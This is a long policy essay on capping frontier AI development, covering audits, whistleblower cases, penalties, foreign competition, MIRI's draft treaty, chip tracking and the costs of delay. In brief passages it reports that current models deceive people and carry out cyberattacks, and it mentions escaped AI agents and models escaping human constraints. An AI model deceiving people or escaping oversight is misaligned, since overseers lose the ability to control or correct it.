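Tests inside a company also have to be expensive enough to be realistic. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute warned in July that cheap tests can understate how well a model can hack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a developer's researchers let a model use $100,000 of computing on a hard problem, an official test that allows it $1,000 could miss skills that appear only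 with the larger budget. The law could require developers to give inspectors as much computing per task as their own staff use.

### What employees can report

A cap would be much easier to enforce if employees could safely report violations to the government. They see more of a company's work than auditors, who see only samples. For example, an engineer who helped to run a "safety" project knows whether its real purpose was to make the next model stronger.

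California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

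Khan points out that a retaliation case needs precise definitions, and that OpenAI's plan for a federal law would protect reports of "severe risks" without defining the term. A cap would make it easier to define which reports are protected. Two engineers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but a report that the company used 45% of its computing power for research when the law allowed 30% clearly describes illegal conduct.

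OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard these cases can be to judge. The company said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and described them as a matter of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

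The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's statements about the case have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

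Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and nobody can now read these to check. A developer has a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, since a leaked training method could help a competitor or a foreign government.

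Whoever is right, the case shows a gap in SB 53. The law doesn't list METR among the people employees may safely tell, because METR is neither a government authority nor a manager at OpenAI. If a government relies on outside evaluators to check a cap, it should protect employees who speak to them and give those employees a secure way to share confidential material. Otherwise, careful employees will tell the evaluators as little as possible.

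Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also complained that when the company answered an earlier letter in August, it left out warnings from its staff. Congress had no official channel for receiving those warnings and learned of them later from the New York Times.

American financial law pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a person whose tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. Top AI researchers earn so much that legal protection alone may not persuade them to risk their careers, but a share of a billion-dollar fine might.

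### Making a violation unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. Its expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

*expected penalty = p × F*

A fine deters the company if *p × F* is greater than the gain, *G*, so *F* must be greater than *G/p*. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could gain $5 billion by secretly exceeding a research limit for 90 days, and has a 25% chance of being caught. The fine would need to exceed $20 billion. None of the existing laws in this table imposes a cap, but their maximum fines show how a similar penalty would work:

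| Maximum penalty | Fine | Expected penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million for one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | Even certain detection is too little |
| EU AI Act: 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.5 billion | $375 million | Even certain detection is too little |
| SB 27, if legislators choose 0.001% of revenue a day | $90 million | $22.5 million | Even certain detection is too little |
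| SB 27, if legislators choose 1% of revenue a day | $45 billion | $11.25 billion | More than 11% |

The $5 billion gain is invented, but the fines in the first three rows would be too small even if the real figure were $2 billion. The $45 billion fine in the last row may be too large to collect, because it would take nine tenths of a year's revenue and a company can't pay more than it owns. A judge might also reduce it as excessive. Better detection is usually cheaper than a very large fine. If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to 50%, the fine would need to exceed only $10 billion.

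The government can also reduce the gain from a violation. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had built with customers' photos. If a developer had to give up an illegal model and all the money earned from it, it would keep the $5 billion only if nobody caught it. With a 25% chance of detection, its expected gain would fall to $3.75 billion, and a fine of just over $15 billion would be enough to deter it. The developer would still keep some of the advantage, because its researchers would remember what they had learned.

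All this assumes that the company is calculating profits. An executive who believes that the first company to automate AI research will dominate the industry for decades may consider no fine too high. That makes injunctions important. An injunction is a court order to stop, and the judge can impose further penalties on anyone who disobeys it. It takes effect immediately, and the court doesn't have to put a dollar value on the violation, but officials have to discover the violation while it can still be stopped.

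Shareholders pay a company's fine, but personal criminal liability falls on the executives who made the decision. If the crime were building a model that was too strong, the error ranges of capability scores would make it very hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Proving that somebody lied would be much easier. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Legislators could apply the same rule to reports on computing power and test results, and use civil penalties for a company that exceeds a limit by mistake.

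Losing its licence would be the most severe penalty for a company, because it could no longer do business. Officials might therefore hesitate to impose this penalty. Hospitals, banks and government departments would lose a service they relied on, as Anthropic's customers did for up to 18 days in June. A regulator could avoid most of this harm by suspending only the permission to train new models and letting existing customers keep using the old ones.

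Companies must also have a strong reason to hand over evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum for 80 incidents would be $200,000, but a court that counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation could impose up to $2.5 billion. Under a cap, the penalty for withholding records should be at least as high as the penalty for the violation they might reveal, because otherwise a guilty company would be better off withholding them.

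### What government testers can do now

The American government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources.

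| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | £66 million |
| Staff | "Tiny", in AP's description, with no permanent director | More than 100 technical staff |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Cooperation with developers, including before release |
| Power to fine a developer or block a model | None | None |

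If one expert costs $500,000 a year, including an office and equipment, $10 million pays for 20 people and leaves nothing for computing. A team of 20 inspectors for each of five developers would cost $50 million a year, not counting the cost of tests. Money isn't the main obstacle, since the companies spend vastly more than that. In January the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

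Britain has shown that a government can recruit good testers. Its institute employs former OpenAI and Google staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, partly with an algorithm of their own. But the institute can only advise, so if it found a model above a legal limit, another part of the government would have to act.

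CAISI has had trouble keeping its leaders. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more influence and money.

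The public can't easily judge, because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking that the centre resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Secrecy would be harder to defend under a cap, because a developer that lost its licence over a secret test would challenge the decision.

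The centre's mission would also make it awkward for it to shut down an American developer's best model. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it the industry's main contact in government and directs it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. The US Atomic Energy Commission once had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. CAISSI's testers could do the measuring for a capability cap, but a different agency should decide on the penalties.

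## Foreign developers, downloadable models and international agreements

Even a well-funded American agency could not inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou or fine its owners. Opponents of a national cap argue that if the United States held back its own companies, Chinese companies would reach the American level within months and then pass it. In their view, the cap would delay dangerous models only slightly, and a rival power would have them first.

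Some people who want the strictest limits accept much of this argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025 because it thinks a halt has to cover every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

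### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag behind the best American models is a rough guide to how long an American lead would last. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capability index. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By early December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to the researcher Sebastian Raschka's calculations from benchmark scores.

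These figures may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. A developer can train its model on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and the leading American companies have some that are stronger than anything they sell.

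How long the lead would last under a cap depends on how fast each side moves. Let *L* be the lead, counted in months of progress at the leaders' old pace. If the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of that pace while the followers move at a fraction *f* of it, the followers catch up after

*L / (f − s)* months.

With a lead of four months, the formula gives these results:

| Followers' pace | Leaders stop completely | Leaders go at half pace |
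|---|---|---|
| Same as the leaders' old pace | 4 months | 8 months |
| Three quarters of it | About 5 months | 16 months |
| Half of it | 8 months | Never |

An American slowdown therefore looks much better if it slows Chinese companies too.

### Copying from the leaders

Distillation is one reason it might. A company can send a stronger model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. If the flaw-finding model's answers included the steps it took to find 100,000 flaws, a competitor could train on those steps and skip much of the trial and error. The competitor doesn't get the weights and can copy only the skills that the stronger model displays. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers often use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

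In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters later reported that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

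Lifland and colleagues use this dependence to answer the foreign-competition objection. They argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill or steal, and worse training methods to steal. Chinese companies would then slow down too, perhaps enough to stay behind.

That reply works if Chinese progress comes mainly from American models, and if American companies can keep their secrets. The evidence on the first point is mixed. According to Reuters, one unnamed official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek has also shown it can do original work. It published a method for training a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first such model, whose full reasoning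 it hid from customers.

The objection is decisive only if Chinese companies could keep up something close to the American pace by themselves, with the chips they can get, and if a short Chinese lead would do lasting harm. Copying can't take a company past the frontier, so a follower should slow down as it catches up, and it would then have to do its own trial and error. Lasting harm is plausible if AI is about to automate AI research, but much less so if progress stays gradual.

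Nobody knows how fast the followers would advance on their own, but they would probably make some progress, more slowly than the leaders. If one country capped its developers, the followers might therefore take between several months and two years to catch up. That delay could be worthwhile if people used the time to improve safety or negotiate. A country that kept its cap permanently would eventually fall behind.

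### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models pose a separate problem for a cap, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them without contacting the developer. If a government ordered Hugging Face to delete a model, the copies people had already downloaded would still work.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards, if it has any. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it received. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before they reach users, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, could turn those fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases.

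Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that downloadable models make it pointless to restrict access to the best closed ones. He is right that no government can keep a capability from criminals once a downloadable model has it. But a lag of four to seven months between closed and downloadable models gives software companies time to use the stronger closed model to find and repair flaws in their software before criminals can download something similar.

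A cap could still forbid domestic developers from publishing the weights of their next models. It could stop cloud companies from renting out computers to run a banned model, which would hinder large-scale use more than use by one person with a few chips. It could also limit further training. MIRI's draft forbids anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to improve an existing model, an amount of computation that would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about ten weeks. This limit would prevent a major upgrade, but not the removal of safeguards, which takes far less computation.

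American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights in China, though. It would also meet resistance at home, because many businesses like open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt them to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Anthropic did not sign a letter defending open models that technology companies published in July. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

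### MIRI's draft treaty

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would form an executive council and bring in as many other countries as they could. The council could act only if both agreed. A technical body would organise inspections, and in an emergency its director could change the limits for 30 days without waiting for a vote.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
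| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

This ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it more than threefold in 2024. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train better general-purpose ones, possibly for decades.

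More efficient training methods would gradually weaken any such ceiling, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose models, faster AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. Governments would interview people who had worked in these fields and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of the draft to defend in an American court. The government has claimed the power to block publication of privately discovered nuclear secrets, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

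Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building within 120 days. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by monitoring their power use and rerunning some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. They could shut down any chips they could not check.

Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year at sites it had not declared, and admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

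If a country cheated, the council could demand closer monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also allows other countries, as a last resort, to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and commits everyone not to treat this as aggression. Neither nuclear power seems likely to accept an attack on its own soil, so the threat is more believable against a smaller country.

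### Plan A and the open letter

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a less restrictive alternative, *AI 2040*. Its "Plan A" is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the text of *AI 2040*, the two governments let AI progress continue under a shared ceiling on capability, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems roughly match the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on making stronger ones safe.

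Under the deal, each country would regulate its own companies and check that the other was doing the same. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added under it, either by using remote switches or because the new data centres had been built in third countries.

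The plan assumes that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If a country with five million chips hid the other 1.5%, those 75,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 11 hours at ordinary efficiency. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on that scale would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough, because it would have much less computing power than the monitored projects. In *Additional research for Plan A*, however, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

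Critics have focused on the politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a country is breaking a deal, but can't give it a reason to stay when its leaders or relative power change. Both sides would also have to trust the inspectors and the equipment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan never explains how the two governments would make decisions. This is a serious gap because the governments would have to agree on every increase in the ceiling, using measurements that companies in one country already dispute.

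The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July asks for much less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), counted 1,134 signatures at launch, including Amodei's, and Willison reports that the total soon reached 1,324.

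| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Pacing the Frontier letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence | Slow it down and steer it | Make a slowdown possible |
| Main limit | 10^24 FLOP for one training run | A capability ceiling that both countries raise together | None |
| Research on better methods | Largely banned | Slowed, with the results made public | No rule |
| Duration | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | Superintelligence delayed until about 2040 | Not stated |

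The letter's modesty helps explain its wide support. OpenAI backed it as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company believes AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident had shaken Altman, who said society might need time to adapt to each new level of capability. Signing commits a company to very little, but it gives governments a reason to fund verification research before they agree on any limit.

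### Keeping track of the chips

Both plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 of them and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult below 100. Governments could use several tools:

| Tool | What it does | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Records who has each chip and where | Manufacturers' sales records, but no international register |
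| Location check | Shows that a chip is near an approved site | Demonstrations on real chips |
| Inspection | Confirms that the chips are there and checks their use | Visits by export officials, but no mutual inspections between the US and China |
| Limited connections | Lets chips run a model but not train a large one | Slow cables, but no tamper-proof version |
| Usage meter | Counts a chip's work and stops it if nobody renews its permit | Designs and research |

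A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in another machine.

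*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make companies verify where their exported chips are. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, companies could choose the method but would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a "kill switch". The Semiconductor Industry Association still opposes the bill and calls such features "complex, costly, and unproven", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The same report says that Nvidia, a member of the association, has developed technology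 that could meet some of the requirements.

Inspectors who know where chips are still don't know what they are used for. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips used only to answer questions. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, which could hinder training while still allowing the chips to be used for answering questions. This difference may be shrinking, because in reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, the model spends much of its time producing answers.

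A usage meter would work like prepaid electricity. The chip would perform a set number of operations, then stop until the regulator sent a new code. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such controls need two to five years of development before they could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Until then, a treaty would need inspectors inside the data centres.

### What chip smuggling reveals

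American export controls have already tested how well a government can track chips around the world, and the results are poor. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission of smuggling he had long denied.

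Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, but told senators that it can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

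The testimony confirmed that chips are smuggled but did not establish how many. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes this uncertainty to long supply chains through many countries and the very small resources of the office that enforces the rules.

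Developers can also get around the controls without smuggling, by using chips remotely. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this with advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this use.

A treaty would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the Chinese government would have agreed to help find the chips. But the government would have to declare chips that Chinese companies had bought illegally, and those companies have years of experience hiding them.

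### What missile inspectors needed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how much access verification can require. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of the missiles and their locations and let inspectors check the lists. By 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

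A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled a banned missile and still made a permitted one that looked very similar, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked departing vehicles big enough to carry the banned missile, sometimes with X-rays. The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019.

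Inspectors succeeded while they had an agreed list, objects they could count and a permanent post at the gate. An AI treaty could include an agreed list, and inspectors could count the chips, but watching the gate would not be enough because, from outside, a data centre training a banned model may look much like one serving customers. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, and a government would worry that they were there to steal its best models.

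### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration opposes global control of AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control". Bloomberg reported that on 19 November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This opposition has not ruled out narrower cooperation, such as a hotline with China for AI incidents. A hotline could help officials explain an escaped AI agent before the other side mistook it for an attack, but it would not limit the AI that anyone builds.

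China sounds more open to international rules. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

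None of this commits China to a cap. Its draft export controls, published on 16 October, cover 23 AI technologies and would restrict deploying some models abroad. But the draft exempts already public technology and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, so Chinese companies could probably keep publishing their models' weights.

China also has a selfish reason to agree to a joint limit. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up a lead, although perhaps one of only a few months. It would also have to let China keep advanced chips under inspection, while senators from both parties are demanding that China get none.

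## What a cap would delay, cost and put at risk

Even if every developer worldwide obeyed a cap that slowed AI, the cap would only delay dangerous systems, and it would delay useful ones too. It would be worthwhile only if the delay were long enough, and people used it well enough, to make up for what everyone lost by waiting.

### How much time a limit buys

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model probably gained only two or three days, according to the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

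In models of this kind, the speed at which AI software improves depends on research effort and on how hard the next improvement is to find. Research effort comes from people, the AI models that help them, and computing power for experiments. Delaying one training run reduces that effort very little. During a six-week delay, Anthropic's researchers can continue their experiments with the models they already have. If, hypothetically, the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for those 42 days would lose about two and a half days of progress.

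In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change when the technology arrives. A commenter on the same page adds that Anthropic also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, a change that the estimate of the training delay leaves out.

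Limits on the whole industry would do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test Amodei's proposed wait before a new AI model may help build the next one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated how a cap on research computing would affect the timing of an "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress that may follow once AI does the research on better AI.

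| Limit | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| At most 15% of computing power for research on better models, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

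Each wait slows research only a little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The compute cap would slow it much more. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making its models more capable, so a 15% cap would cut the computing power for that work by more than three quarters. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8.

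All these figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model and changed how fast AI gets better at judging which research results will matter in real use. In the model, AI that matches top experts at almost everything arrives in June 2027 under the original assumption, and in February 2029 if that judgement improves at a sixth of the speed. That 20-month difference is longer than any delay in the table.

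Researchers also disagree about how much a ceiling on training compute would slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that halving the growth of computing power would halve growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, because discovering better methods also takes computing power. But in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that about half could have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. On that evidence, a ceiling would slow the discovery of new methods much less than the first paper implies.

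Governments may never impose a limit strong enough to matter. In Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, a panel of professional forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or compulsory, would delay expert-level AI by a year or more. They disagreed widely about how quickly China would catch up.

### When a delay is worth its cost

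A delay is worth its cost if

*fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > benefits forgone*

Suppose a one-year delay would cost the world $2 trillion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $200 trillion. To be worth it, the delay would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%, because $2 trillion is 1% of $200 trillion. If the delay cost $10 trillion, it would have to lower the chance by at least five points.

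Both starting figures are invented, and a loss of $200 trillion is less than two years of the world's output. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the same delay. A shorter delay would also need a smaller reduction to justify it. At $2 trillion a year, a three-day delay would cost about $16 billion, which would be worth paying to reduce the risk of a $200 trillion loss by one in 12,000.

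It is hard to estimate how much a delay would improve safety. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland doubts that it would be nearly enough. A cap could even increase the risk, for instance by giving the lead to a less careful foreign developer, and it would then not be worth even a small cost. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the danger of losing the lead manageable because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

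### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The break-even rule treats an extra dollar as equally valuable however rich people already are. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), drops that assumption. In his simplest model, society decides how many years to use an AI that makes consumption grow by a rate *g* each year but has a chance *δ* of killing everyone each year. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

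*g > δ × v*

Jones sets *v* at 6 for today, meaning that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. If growth is 10% and the chance of extinction is 1% a year, the gain is 10% and the loss is 6%, so society should use the AI. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so *v* rises, and society should stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10 and the loss equals the gain.

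How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value people place on extra consumption falls as they get richer. The same rate determines their attitude to risk, because someone who would gain little from being much richer has little reason to gamble for it.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
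| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

People in the first row accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, and those in the third row stop using the AI within three years. If the danger were 2% a year, the loss would start at 12% and none of them should use the AI at all. Jones also finds that even cautious people should accept far more danger if AI lengthens their lives, because the risk they take with lives could then also save lives.

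In the model, the yearly risk is fixed, but supporters of a cap hope that waiting will reduce it. If safety research cut the risk from 2% a year to 0.5%, the loss would fall from 12% to 3%, and an AI that had been too dangerous for anyone to use would become worth using.

### What people would do with the time

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his September essay, he recalls that that year's models could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can find out why and test remedies. Amodei wants to use the extra time for that work and public debate, though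 he still opposes stopping development altogether.

His argument works for laboratory research but is weaker for politics. Legislators didn't need a deceptive model in 2023 to start writing laws, train inspectors or build a register of chips. If California's SB 27 gained a year, Lifland and colleagues would use part of it to seek more time through Congress and international talks. They would use another part for safety research and ways to stop a few people from using AI to take power. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests that a company that pauses training could move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow.

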